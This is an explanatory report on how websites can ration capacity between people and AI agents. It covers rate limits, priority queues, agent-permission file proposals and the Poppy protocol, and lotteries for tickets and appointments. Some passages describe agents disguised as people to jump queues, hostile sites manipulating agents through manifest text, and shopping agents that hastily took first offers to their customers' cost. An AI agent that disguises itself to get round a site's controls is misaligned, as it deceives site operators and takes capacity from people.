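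Many sites limit visitors with a *token bucket*, in which each request uses one token. Suppose the restaurant's site gives each visitor a bucket of 15 tokens, adds a new one every five seconds until the bucket is full again, and refuses requests when the bucket is empty. If opening a page takes one request, a visitor can open at most 15 + *t*/5 pages in any *t* seconds, which is 27 in the first minute and 12 a minute after that.

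The bucket allows short bursts, and its refill rate sets the long-run pace. Someone who clicks quickly through 14 pages never notices the limit, but an agent that checks for a free table every second empties the bucket after about 19 seconds.

Sites often apply several limits at once. HeroUI's *Usage limits* allows 120 requests a minute for each API key (a password that a program sends with its requests) and 600 a minute for each agent, shared by all its keys. Five keys at their limit therefore use up the agent's allowance. A sample in a blog post by the software company Anon combines limits of 1,000 requests an hour and 50 a second. An agent sending 50 requests a second would use up its hourly allowance in 20 seconds.

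An ordinary rate limit stays the same however busy the site is, so it doesn't make agents yield. A site can instead have all its agents share one token bucket and refill it with whatever capacity people leave unused. If the site can serve 100 requests a second and people sent 60 in the last second, the agents' bucket gets 40 tokens. If people sent only 20, it gets 80.

### What a refusal should contain

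When a site refuses excess requests with the status code 429, it can add a line named Retry-After, which gives the number of seconds to wait or the date and time to try again. The code 503, "Service Unavailable", can carry the same line, and it fits better when the site is overloaded but the agent hasn't sent too many requests.

The site can usually work out the wait from its own queue. If 1,200 agent requests are waiting and the site is serving 40 a second, a new agent should come back in 30 seconds.

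Anon points out that agents guess how long to wait if Retry-After is missing. It recommends also sending the limit, the number of requests left and the time the limit resets. But more fields mean more chances for error. Anon's sample gives the reset time twice, with values about two years apart.

*I built an open spec because every bad 429 was costing me*, by the developer snapsynapse, describes how a polite agent can still waste a site's capacity. An agent hit the limit on the developer's scanning tool, waited 60 seconds as instructed and tried again. It could not tell whether the tool already had a stored result for the same website, or whether the limit was a short cooldown or a daily quota. Each vague refusal led to more requests. A reply that linked to the stored result would have ended the exchange.

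### Putting people first

Suppose a site can serve 100 requests a second, and people send 60 while agents send 80. The site must drop 40 of the 140 requests. If it chooses them without regard to who sent them, about 29% of everyone's requests fail, so people lose about 17 of their 60.

The success rate for a single request understates the trouble people have, because one visit takes many requests. In the *Proof-of-Agentness* experiment, the median person made 14. If each request has a 71% chance of success, fewer than one visit in a hundred will complete all 14 without a failure. People then reload the page, which puts more load on the site.

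If the site keeps separate queues for people and agents, and takes an agent's request only when no person's request is waiting, all 60 of the people's requests succeed. The remaining capacity serves 40 of the agents' 80 requests, and the other 40 have to wait.

| Requests per second | People's requests served | Agents' requests served |
|---|---|---|
| People send 60, no priority | 43 of 60 | 57 of 80 |
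| People send 60, people first | 60 of 60 | 40 of 80 |
| People send 100, no priority | 56 of 100 | 44 of 80 |
| People send 100, people first | 100 of 100 | 0 of 80 |
| People send 100, people first, 10 reserved for agents | 90 of 100 | 10 of 80 |

Waiting only helps if the rush ends. If it lasts ten minutes, the agents' queue grows by 40 requests a second and reaches 24,000. If people then send 20 requests a second, leaving room for 80 from agents, the last agent in the queue still waits five minutes, much longer than most programs will wait for a page. So the site should keep the agents' queue short and refuse further agent requests with a Retry-After time. Engineers call this *load shedding*.

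It is better for a busy site to admit or refuse whole visits than single requests. If it serves half the agents' requests at random, an agent that needs ten pages has about one chance in a thousand of getting them all at the first try. In the example, agents start eight ten-page visits a second, and the site has room for four. It can let four in, give each a temporary pass for its remaining pages, and ask the other four to come back later. The queue that Lù and colleagues proposed for agents works roughly this way. The site can also refuse an agent that is refreshing a price list before one that has already filled in a booking form, because refusing the second wastes all the pages it has already loaded.

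When people alone send 100 requests a second, strict priority shuts agents out completely. A few minutes of this would do little harm, but on a site that fills up every evening, an agent might never get in during those hours. A user who relies on an agent because she can't manage the form herself would be shut out too, and makers would have a strong reason to disguise their agents as people.

Reserving ten requests a second for agents avoids this. Under the shared bucket, the agents' refill becomes 100 minus the people's requests, but never less than ten. When people send 60 requests a second, the reserve changes nothing. When they send 100, people lose a tenth of their requests, and the site serves one in eight of the agents'.

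Reserving some of a site's capacity for agents departs from the duty to yield, and a site could reasonably prefer a smaller reserve or none. A modest reserve seems worth having because it takes capacity from people only when they would nearly fill the site by themselves. A site that is this busy every evening needs more servers anyway. Alternatively, a site could raise an agent's priority the longer it waits, so that after perhaps fifteen minutes it joins the people's queue. This delays people little when few agents are waiting, but a long rush would eventually move thousands of agents into the people's queue together.

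### How an agent should wait

When a site sends a Retry-After time, an agent should wait that long before trying again. None of the AI services that Chen and colleagues tested did so. If the site gives no time, the usual method is to double the wait after each refusal: one second, then two, four, eight and sixteen. The agent then makes six attempts in 31 seconds, compared with 32 attempts if it tried every second.

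The saving matters because retries pile up. In the example without priority, the site turns away 40 requests in the first second. If every refused request came back a second later, the site would receive 180 requests in the next second and 500 in the tenth, when it could serve only one in five.

Sample code from one small service for agents shows how easily giving way can go wrong. The code, in Abbababa's *Rate Limits*, doubles the delay after each refusal but never reads Retry-After. The same page warns that repeatedly retrying without waiting for Retry-After is abusive and may lead to a customer losing its key. A developer who copied the sample could break this rule without noticing.

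Agents that a site has turned away also shouldn't all return at the same moment. Suppose a site refuses 400 requests over ten seconds and tells the agents that it will reopen at noon. If they all return at noon, the site gets 400 requests at once. The requests would be spread out if each agent waited a random extra time. HeroUI likewise advises against simultaneous retries and suggests putting requests through one central queue.

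An agent can safely retry a search, but retrying a restaurant booking may reserve a second table. If the confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the first booking went through. The standard remedy is to attach a unique number to the booking, so that the site can recognise a repeat and return the original answer. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) lists messages that can be safely repeated in this way among the features of a toolkit for Poppy, the protocol that Meta and Sierra are leading. Without that safeguard, an agent that has sent a booking and heard nothing should check the user's reservations before trying again.

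An agent can avoid busy times when its user isn't in a hurry. Someone who wants the cheapest kettle by Thursday doesn't mind whether the agent checks the shops at six in the evening or four in the morning. The agent has to ask for the deadline or guess it from the request, and use the shop's time zone to find the quiet hours. It also needs to pick a random minute, or thousands of agents will arrive at exactly four o'clock. Waiting for a quiet time doesn't work for urgent requests, such as booking a restaurant table for tonight.

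An agent that stores pages, which is called *caching*, can skip some requests entirely and download less on others. To check that its copy is current, it can send back the label the site gave that version of the page. If nothing has changed, the site replies with the code 304 and no page. This saves bandwidth, but the server may still have to query its database to check for changes, so it helps a picture library more than a booking site.

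Identifying agents makes caching harder. In Chowdhury's scheme, a site marks a page as private when it sends a signed receipt with it, so that a shared cache can't give one operator another's receipt. If ten signed agents ask for the same recipe, the site's own server has to answer all ten requests, even though a nearby cache could have answered nine of them. Unsigned requests can still use the cache. A site that wants both identification and caching could ask for signatures only on pages that take a lot of computation to produce or differ from visitor to visitor.

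### Background transfers

Large downloads can yield more gracefully by using LEDBAT (Low Extra Delay Background Transport). RFC 6817, an experimental specification from 2012, defines it. LEDBAT lets a transfer use spare capacity on an internet connection and back off before it slows other traffic. BitTorrent uses this approach for sharing files, and Apple has used it for software updates.

LEDBAT relies on the fact that data waits in line when a connection gets busy. It works like this:

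1. The sender marks each packet of data with the time it left, and the receiver reports how long the packet took.
2. The sender remembers the shortest recent time, say 20 milliseconds, and treats it as the time the journey takes when nobody is queuing.
3. If a packet now takes 50 milliseconds, the sender infers that it spent 30 of them in a queue.
4. The sender compares this with a target, which may be at most 100 milliseconds. It speeds up while the queuing time is below the target and slows down when it is above.

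A LEDBAT transfer changes its speed in proportion to (target − queuing time) ÷ target. With a target of 100 milliseconds and a queuing time of 30, it speeds up at 70% of the maximum rate. If the queuing time is 100, it holds steady, and at 150 it slows down. An ordinary transfer keeps speeding up until the queue overflows and it loses data, so the LEDBAT transfer gives way to it.

LEDBAT would have suited the hour after Jimmy Carter's death, when a few of Wikimedia's connections were full. Bots' background picture downloads could have slowed automatically to make room for people watching a video of an old Carter debate. But the sender controls the speed, and when an agent downloads something, the sender is the website. Wikimedia would have had to recognise the bots and use LEDBAT for their connections. A variant named rLEDBAT puts the control at the receiving end, so an agent could use it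 without the site's help.

LEDBAT does almost nothing to help an agent give way when booking a table. The pages are small, and the bottleneck is usually the site's database, which LEDBAT can't detect because it measures delays on the network.

Web requests can also carry a line named Priority, defined in RFC 9218, that rates their urgency from 0 to 7, with 7 reserved for background work such as software updates. Browsers mostly use it to get a page's text before its pictures, and RFC 9218 generally advises servers not to use it to rank different visitors against each other. That advice makes sense for high urgency, since everyone would claim it. But an agent's maker has no reason to lie to be served last, so a site could safely believe any agent that marked its requests as background. This is probably the easiest way for a well-meaning agent maker to start yielding, provided some sites begin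 to act on the label.

### What the proposed files can express

Four recent proposals would let sites and agents exchange rules about access, but none has a field where a site owner could ask agents to give way to people.

| Proposal | What it can state about limits | Who enforces it | Field for giving way to people | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-permissions.json | Requests per period for each action, simultaneous requests, times of day | The agent's own software; the site may add checks | None, but a site can write it as a guideline | A code library for agents and a tool that writes the file |
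| agents.txt | Amount of text per day for each class of agent | The site, going by what the agent declares | None | A proposal with a sample file |
| terms.txt | No rate, but a price per request | The site | None | A prototype |
| Agent card in the Web Bot Auth registry draft | How fast the agent expects to go and what makes it slow down | Nobody; the agent describes itself | None, though `rate-control` comes close | An unfinished draft |

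In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, which proposes agent-permissions.json, each rule names an action, the part of the page it applies to and whether agents may do it, and can add conditions. A restaurant could write this one:

```
{
  "verb": "submit_form",
  "selector": "#book-table",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "human_in_the_loop": true,
    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 2, "window_seconds": 3600 }
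  }
}
```

An agent may submit the booking form twice an hour, and only after a person has approved it. The software that drives the agent's browser can check this rule before each click, so compliance doesn't depend on the language model. The same software seems the right place to enforce a duty to yield.

The restaurant could state the duty in the file's other section, which holds guidelines in ordinary English, such as "You MUST wait if the site is busy." The agent's model would have to interpret this, and it might not know whether the site is busy. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* also warns that a hostile site could use these guidelines to manipulate agents, so makers should treat them with suspicion. A dedicated field would be better, and the format allows one because new fields can be optional. But agents that don't recognise the field may ignore it, so in its first years it would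 mostly reach agents whose makers had chosen to support it.

Bandara and colleagues propose agents.txt. In their sample, a personal agent may read 100,000 tokens a day, and an agent acting for a subscriber has no limit. Tokens here are the small chunks of text a language model reads, not the permits in a token bucket. A daily allowance doesn't limit how fast or at what time of day an agent reads. At 2,000 tokens a page, an agent could open 50 pages in one minute on Friday evening and stay within the rules. The allowance also measures how much the agent reads, not how much work the site does, and a short list of free tables can take more work to produce than a long article.

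Bandara and colleagues say that agents.txt isn't an honour system, because the site can apply the matching rule to each request. But the match depends on the purpose the agent declares, so a training crawler that calls itself a personal agent gets a personal agent's allowance, even if it has to sign its requests.

Chowdhury's terms.txt lets a site allow, charge for or deny access by section and by purpose. The sample file charges agents one cent a request for premium articles. The file can influence busy periods only through the price, and the sample has no field for times, so a site that wanted to charge more on Friday evenings would have to replace the file twice a week. Chowdhury also recommends limiting each operator's request rate, but as a defence against attacks that overload the signature check, not as a term that agents can read in advance.

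In the fourth proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), the agent's operator publishes a file of facts about its bot to go with its signatures. Guerreiro and Meunier work at Cloudflare and Kirazci at Amazon. One field, `rate-expectation`, gives the traffic to expect, for example an average of 10 requests a second with a maximum of 100. That maximum would use all the capacity of the site in the worked example. Another field, `rate-control`, gives the ways a site can slow the bot down, such as answering with 429. A third shows whether the bot fetches for a user or crawls on its own.

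`rate-control` is the most useful field in any of the four for a duty to yield, because a site can learn from it which signal will work. But every field is optional, and the format for both rate fields is still marked "TODO" in the version of 27 October. The IETF working group on Web Bot Auth hasn't adopted the draft, which expires at the end of April 2027 unless someone renews it.

### Poppy

PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) names Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as the developers of Poppy, or the Personal Agent Protocol. The group announced it on 6 October and went through four drafts in a month, according to Lane (2026) in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*. Version 1.0 came out in mid-November. Stripe and Shopify were already taking part in a rival protocol run by Visa, as Dina (2026)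 reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*.

A company that supports Poppy publishes a file named poppy.json at a fixed address on its site. The protocol's website, Personal Agent Protocol, describes options between blocking agents and giving them full access. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval before the agent books. The user can restrict the agent further. According to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, the first draft offered only a choice between reading and making changes, with finer limits planned for later.

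Reported adoption is wide. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that every Shopify store publishes the file automatically, that Meta's Muse looks for it first on every site it visits, and that more than 100 companies are design partners. *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026) notes that Shopify has merchants in more than 175 countries. But on 17 November, the files at three Shopify stores and at Mercury, a financial technology company, still followed version 0.4, which the specification makes incompatible with 1.0. An agent built only for 1.0 couldn't use those files.

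According to PyTorchKR, poppy.json contains details of the company, a list of its APIs, the permissions an agent can request, and the address of the company's own agent if it has one. That list includes no rate limit or priority. Poppy mostly covers what an agent may do, which is the equal-access half of the proposal, and it lets a company give an agent fewer permissions than the user has.

It might still be the best place to add a duty to yield. Version 1.0 allows extensions that add features without changing the core, and Shopify helped write one for commerce. Version 1.0 also gives companies more ways to guide agents, which could include asking them to come back after nine. An extension that Shopify switched on would reach all its stores at once, as the poppy.json file did. But the companies that would have to agree to it also make or welcome agents, so they may not be eager to make their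 own customers' agents wait.

### Sites that don't publish their load

An agent can only give way if it knows the site is busy, and outsiders usually can't see how much traffic a site has. An owner might not want to publish live traffic figures, because they would help an attacker judge how many more requests would bring the site down. The owner can instead refuse requests with a Retry-After time, or add a line to each reply indicating whether agents should slow down.

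Many small sites won't do even that, but an agent can still borrow LEDBAT's idea and time the site's replies. For example, it could wait ten times as long as the last page took to load before opening the next. If the restaurant's booking page loads in 0.4 seconds on a quiet afternoon, the agent waits four seconds. If the page takes two seconds on Friday evening, the agent waits 20. Some crawlers already pace themselves this way, and the site doesn't have to do anything.

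A page can load slowly because it is heavy or the user's Wi-Fi is poor, even when the site isn't busy. The agent then waits a few seconds longer than it needs to, which seems acceptable. This method also avoids LEDBAT's better-known flaw, which is that it treats a crowded delay as normal if the transfer starts when the line is already crowded. An agent that visits the restaurant for the first time at six on a Friday still waits 20 seconds between pages, because it doesn't need to know how fast they load on a quiet day.

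### Agents that won't wait

A site that recognises an agent can put it in the second queue without its cooperation. An unrecognised agent joins the people's queue, and agents that declared themselves bear most of the resulting delay.

In the worked example, agents send 80 requests a second. If 20 of those come from agents that pass for people, the first queue holds 80 requests a second, which leaves room for 20 of the 60 that declared agents send. If 40 come from disguised agents, the first queue takes all of the site's capacity and declared agents get nothing. People barely notice until the disguised share grows larger. So the makers who declare their agents would be the first to complain, and some would probably stop declaring them.

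The site can fix this by limiting the first queue as well. Suppose the 40 disguised requests come from 40 agents that each check for a free table every second. If each visitor has a token bucket that holds 15 requests and regains one every five seconds, those agents soon drop to a total of eight requests a second. The first queue then takes 68 requests a second, which leaves room for 32 of the 40 that declared agents want, or 80%. A disguised agent that stays within this limit uses no more than a busy person might, so it does others little harm.

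A bucket for each visitor only works if the site can tell visitors apart. An agent with an account or a key, like Abbababa's customers, has something to lose if it ignores refusals. On a page open to everyone, bots can spread their requests across many network addresses, as Tech Policy Press points out, and each address gets its own bucket.

### Many users behind one address

Agents that run on their provider's machines have the opposite problem, because a site may count many users as one visitor. Suppose a provider sends the requests of 100 users through one network address, and the restaurant gives each address a bucket of 15 tokens. After the first few seconds, those 100 people share 12 pages a minute, or about one page every eight minutes each, while someone browsing from home gets all 12. The provider can avoid this limit by spreading its agents over a thousand addresses, so the limit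 most affects companies like Google that publish theirs.

Phone companies and universities often put many people behind one IP address, so a per-address limit strict enough to stop agents may also lock out everyone in a dormitory.

A site could instead set each provider's limit according to how many users the provider is serving. HeroUI partly does this by stacking two limits, one for each key and a larger one for each agent. For ordinary websites, the most promising option is to give each user a different pseudonym on each site, as Chowdhury's delegation tokens do. Charles's toolkit for Poppy already includes such a pseudonym, so a shop could set a separate limit for each signed-in user. Poppy sessions start signed out, and for signed-out sessions the shop would still have to rely on the provider's count of its users.

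A provider with one allowance for many users also has to decide who goes first. It could put someone standing outside a restaurant ahead of someone shopping for a kettle they don't need until Thursday. A website couldn't do this because it has no information about why anyone sent the agent. The provider could also sell priority to users on its most expensive plan, and the site would have no way to detect that either.

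## Who gets the last ticket or the next appointment?

When 5,000 people want 1,000 concert tickets, 4,000 of them will go without, however many servers the site has.

Suppose each of the 5,000 people wants one ticket and 1,000 of them send fast agents. If the site serves whoever arrives first, the agents take every ticket before most people have finished loading the page. If agents yield, the tickets go to people among the 4,000 who didn't send one. If the site draws names, with one entry per person, everyone has the same chance with or without an agent.

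| Rule | Chance for someone at a screen | Chance for someone who sent an agent |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0% | 100% |
| Agents yield to people | 25% | 0% |
| Draw, one entry per person | 20% | 20% |

On these numbers, a strict duty to yield is as lopsided as the race it replaces. Compared with the draw, it raises the chances of people at screens by five percentage points and lowers those of the agents' users by twenty. It might not change much in the end, since anyone who knew the rule would log on themselves. If all 1,000 of the agents' users did, everyone would have the same 20% chance as in the draw, but 5,000 people would have to be at a screen when the sale opened.

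### Ticket resellers and the BOTS Act

Most of what governments know about software and scarce goods comes from ticket resale. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which Congress passed in 2016, forbids getting around a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits or its rules about the order of purchase. It also forbids selling tickets obtained that way. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices*, doesn't ban bots themselves.

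The FTC had used the Act only once before 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). That was in 2021, when it accused three New York brokers of using automated software, hidden network addresses and hundreds of fake accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The penalties came to more than $31 million, but the FTC settled for $3.7 million because the brokers couldn't afford to pay the full amount.

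President Trump made the Act a priority by executive order in March 2025, and three more cases followed. In the first, the FTC accused Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, of using thousands of accounts in false names to exceed purchase limits. The company replied that it used people, not bots, to buy tickets. In April 2026 Judge George Levi Russell III found that the Act can apply to purchases made without automation, the concert trade magazine Pollstar reports.

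The second case is against Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation. The FTC says they tolerated brokers who broke the limits because they earned fees from the brokers' purchases and then from both the broker and the fan on each resale. It cites an internal review that found five brokers with 6,345 Ticketmaster accounts and 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events (TicketNews, 2025). Together, the five averaged about 95 tickets per event. *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026. Live Nation argues that the FTC is distorting the Act to punish Ticketmaster for other people's scalping.

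The third case ended in a settlement in July 2026. According to the FTC, a Georgia broker, Elite Events, used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to one Metallica concert where the limit was six. It paid $50 to $270 a ticket and resold them for $100 to $400. The settlement sets a penalty of more than $10.7 million but suspends all except $300,000, because the firm and its owners couldn't pay in full.

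Fines like this probably don't deter anyone. If the Metallica tickets sold at the midpoints of both price ranges, Elite made roughly $25,000 on them, so a dozen such concerts would cover the $300,000 fine. The FTC says Elite got around the limits at more than 2,400 events. The settlement also bars Elite from using multiple accounts or paying with anyone else's card, which probably hurts it more than the fine. Nobody seems to have measured whether ordinary fans now get more tickets.

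### A fan's own agent

A fan who sends an agent to buy two tickets has little in common with Elite. The agent buys in her name, pays with her card and stops at her limit. Equal access already excludes resale bots, because brokers use them mainly to exceed the limit.

The BOTS Act draws a similar line. An agent that buys two tickets without circumventing any controls doesn't seem to violate the Act. S. 196, a bill now before the Senate, would add an express ban on software that automates ticket buying, but only if the software also circumvents a seller's controls, according to *Senate Report 119-57*.

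The part of the Act about the order of purchase could still apply to a fan's agent. Suppose Ticketmaster announced that people go first and put agents in a second queue. An agent that posed as a person to join the first queue would be getting around a control that maintains a posted purchasing order, which is close to the Act's wording. No court has considered this. If this reading is right, American law would already support a duty to yield at concerts where the ticket seller chose to adopt one. It wouldn't cover a restaurant's last table, because the Act applies only to events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

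The duty would do little to stop scalpers, though. Elite employed hundreds of people to buy tickets by hand. Under a rule that ranks people ahead of software, Elite's staff would go ahead of a fan's agent.

### When the fastest agent wins

First come, first served also affects which businesses agents buy from. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. A shopping agent could search for businesses, send them messages, receive proposals and pay for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller had 33 customers and 99 businesses. All the menus, prices and requests were synthetic, and the team ran each experiment five times.

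Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. It was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

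A customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of several equally good offers. But haste seems to have done some harm. When agents received a hundred search results instead of three, their customers were worse off, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

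The models are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test of reply speed on newer ones. The nearest check tested list order instead. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, showing each pair in both orders. Five models, all with at most about eight billion parameters, picked the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still reports a strong bias towards earlier items among the AI shoppers it audited in October.

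An agent's maker could largely remove the advantage sellers get from replying first by having the agent wait five minutes and then compare all the offers that have arrived. A duty to yield wouldn't help, because it ranks buyers, and here sellers are competing. A restaurant owner who answers messages between courses would still lose to a competitor with a chatbot.

### What racing costs in finance

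Economists have measured this kind of race closely in financial markets. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, examines two securities that follow the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the Chicago price moves, the New York price is briefly out of date, and the first trader to notice makes a profit.

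As traders became much faster, the typical arbitrage opportunity between Chicago and New York went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Budish, Matteo Aquilina and Peter O'Neill later studied records from the London Stock Exchange that included the failed attempts. For a typical large company's shares, a race occurred about once a minute and usually ended within 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading. Each was worth only a few pounds, but the three estimated that races cost investors in the world's stock markets about $5 billion a year.

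Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. An order that arrived a millionth of a second early would gain nothing, so traders would have to compete on price. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which may learn to race one another, or to delay on purpose, even when none of them is malfunctioning.

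Batching also makes prices slightly slower to reflect news. Exchanges have mostly kept continuous trading, and Taiwan's, which had long matched orders in batches, switched to it in 2020.

A ticket seller would lose much less by batching orders, since the value of a concert ticket doesn't change by the millisecond months before the show. But many artists don't want the highest bidder to win, so the seller needs a way other than price to choose among the orders in a batch.

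### Drawing lots

Economists have a worked-out answer for appointments. In 2015 the German Foreign Office asked for help with its visa bookings, after scalpers had charged up to $500 for free appointments at consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, describe how the scalpers worked:

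1. A scalper's software watches the booking site and takes new slots under invented names as soon as they appear.
2. Someone who needs a visa finds no free slots and pays the scalper for one.
3. The scalper cancels the invented booking, which puts the slot back on the site, and immediately books it again in the customer's real name.

Consulate staff who check identity find nothing wrong, because the appointment is now in the customer's name. The Foreign Office tried adding slots, delaying the return of cancelled ones, allocating some by email and handing the work to private firms, but scalpers were still active in 2019.

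Hakimov and colleagues propose collecting applications for a day and drawing lots in the evening. A cancelled slot goes into the next day's draw, so a scalper can't transfer it to a customer. In a laboratory test, some participants played scalpers and others played people who needed appointments. When demand was high, scalpers made money under first come, first served. Under the draw, fewer than 20% of scalpers took part by the final round, and those who did made no profit.

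They also explain why an identity check alone would fail. If scalpers were still faster than everyone else, customers would hire them to book in the customers' names from the start. A user-directed agent does nearly the same thing. It books honestly for the person who sent it, but people without an agent still lose out. In a draw, neither paying a scalper nor sending an agent gives someone a better chance than applying alone, though an agent can still remember the deadline and fill in the form for its user.

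The draw also exposes a problem with asking agents to yield a scarce good. Suppose a restaurant has one table left on Friday. An agent finds it at noon, and a person comes looking at half past. At noon there was nobody to yield to, so the agent could take the table without breaking the duty. For the duty to have any effect, the restaurant must hold the agent's request for a while, perhaps an hour, to see whether a person wants the table too. But if the restaurant collects requests for an hour, it can just as easily draw one at random, and then it doesn't need to know which came from agents.

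An hour-long draw is too slow for some goods. A restaurant with a cancellation at seven can't run a draw that closes at eight, and someone who needs a table tonight may prefer a definite no to a maybe. For goods like these, first come, first served is probably unavoidable, and asking agents to hold back for a few minutes is about as much as anyone can do.

### Permits and tables

America's public lands already use lotteries to allocate permits. The Wave, a sandstone formation on the Arizona-Utah border, is limited to 64 visitors a day, all chosen through online government lotteries. For the lottery held two days ahead, applicants must be nearby, which the site checks through their phones. People who want to raft the Grand Canyon without a commercial guide enter a weighted lottery that gives extra chances to those who haven't been recently. It replaced a waiting list on which people had spent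 more than a decade.

These draws have ended the race to book first, but permits are no easier to get. Many ordinary campsites still go to the first person to click when bookings open, which is when an agent helps most.

Restaurants have mostly had help from the law instead. Since February 2025, New York has barred outside services from listing or selling a table without the restaurant's written agreement. The law targets resale, where brokers had been selling tables at popular restaurants for hundreds of dollars. It doesn't restrict an agent that books dinner for its own user, so it won't stop agents from taking the best tables a second after they appear. A restaurant that wants to prevent this can accept requests for its June tables for an hour, then assign the tables by lottery.

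### Proving that each entry is a different person

A draw is unfair if someone can enter it under many names. If a reseller enters the concert draw under 5,000 invented names, the number of entries doubles to 10,000. Each real buyer's chance of a ticket then falls from 20% to 10%, and the reseller can expect to win 500 tickets.

Ticket sellers already look for signs that two accounts belong to the same buyer, such as a shared credit card, phone number or network address. Elite got past these checks with thousands of virtual card numbers and services that disguised its location. A passport or driving licence check is harder to get past, but it means collecting sensitive records from thousands of people, most of whom won't get a ticket. Hackers who broke into Ticketmaster's data in 2024 claimed to have taken the details of 560 million customers, and a breach like that would do more harm if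 it included copies of passports.

The site can ask fewer people for identification by checking only the winners. It draws names from the list of 10,000 and asks each one for identification. Half fail, so it draws about 2,000 names to fill 1,000 places. Only 1,000 real people have to show a document, instead of all 5,000, and each real buyer's chance is back to 20%. The site can delete the records after the concert.

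That still excludes people who have no identity document, and it stops a winner who falls ill from giving her ticket to a friend. Sellers usually address the second problem by letting her return the ticket for the price she paid. Anonymous credentials could eventually let a site count people without learning their names, though somebody would first have to issue the credentials to most of the public.

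Agents create a new problem for draws by making it almost effortless to enter. If another 15,000 people with a mild interest in the band tell their agents to enter every draw, everyone's chance of winning falls from 20% to 5%, including that of fans who would have queued overnight. A site can discourage this by automatically charging each winner's card, because most people won't let an agent enter them for a $150 ticket they don't much want.

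### Waiting rooms

Many big sales already use a *waiting room*, a page that holds visitors until the shop can serve them. Some give everyone who arrives before the sale opens a random place in the queue, which makes them a kind of lottery, but visitors still have to be online at the right moment.

Suppose the concert sale opens at ten on a weekday, and half of the 4,000 people who would try to buy tickets themselves are at work or asleep. The other 2,000 join the waiting room with the 1,000 agents, and each has a one-in-three chance of a ticket, while the absent 2,000 have no chance. Agents can join at any hour, so a waiting room that admits them favours their users even though it ignores speed.

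Some agents currently can't use waiting rooms. Gant writes in *Intent and identity* that agents may stall there because they can't work out what is happening. Gant's employer, Queue-it, sells waiting rooms and is developing a way for agents to join a queue as people do. Each agent would present a trusted organisation's certificate that vouches for it without naming its user. A shop could then require more proof for some sales than for others.

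Like a signed request, the certificate wouldn't show how many people a hundred agents were acting for. A waiting room would therefore need proof that each person held only one place, as any other draw would.

### Letting price decide

A seller could avoid queues and draws by charging more. In *Conversation with FTC Bureau of Consumer Protection Director*, Mufarrige (2026), who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, explains that ticket races exist because artists often set prices below what the market would pay, so that more of their fans can afford to come. Mufarrige calls it inefficient for brokers to invest heavily just to be first in line. If 1,000 tickets cost $100 each and resell for $300, brokers can compete for up to $200,000 in markup, and they will spend some of it on software and clickers instead of it reaching the band or its fans.

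Budish and Aditya Bhave argue that the only remedies that can work are charging the market price or banning resale. They found that Ticketmaster's auctions in the mid-2000s roughly doubled performers' revenue and removed nearly all of the resale profit, but the company stopped holding them.

In an auction it doesn't matter much whether a person or an agent places the bid, because bidders only need to prove that they can pay. The drawback is that the 1,000 richest or keenest fans get the tickets. An artist who wants the rest to have a chance can hold a draw with names on the tickets, which is in effect the ban on resale that Budish and Bhave allow as the alternative.

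### Public services

A fan who misses one concert can go to another, but someone who needs a driving licence in Britain has to take a test with the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). At the end of June 2025 the average wait for a test was 21.8 weeks, according to the driving school 5day. Auto Express' *Driving test booking rules shake-up* reports that businesses had been booking tests in bulk and reselling them for up to £200, more than three times the official fee.

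The agency responded on 31 March 2026 by cutting the number of times a learner may change a booking from six to two. Since 12 May it has been illegal for anyone, including a driving instructor, to book a test on a learner's behalf, according to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026). Bots and automated searching also break the terms of the booking service. DVSA's *New driving test booking rules* says the agency has suspended online booking for 1,178 licence numbers after detecting unusual activity.

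That is a small number beside the nearly two million car tests a year, and suspensions don't show that honest learners now get a test sooner. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told MPs that waits were unlikely to fall to the target of seven weeks by summer 2026. Tighter booking rules can change who gets a test, but providing more tests depends on examiners. One comment in Newswav's *What learner drivers need to know about changes to driving test booking* says the lasting remedy is to recruit and keep them.

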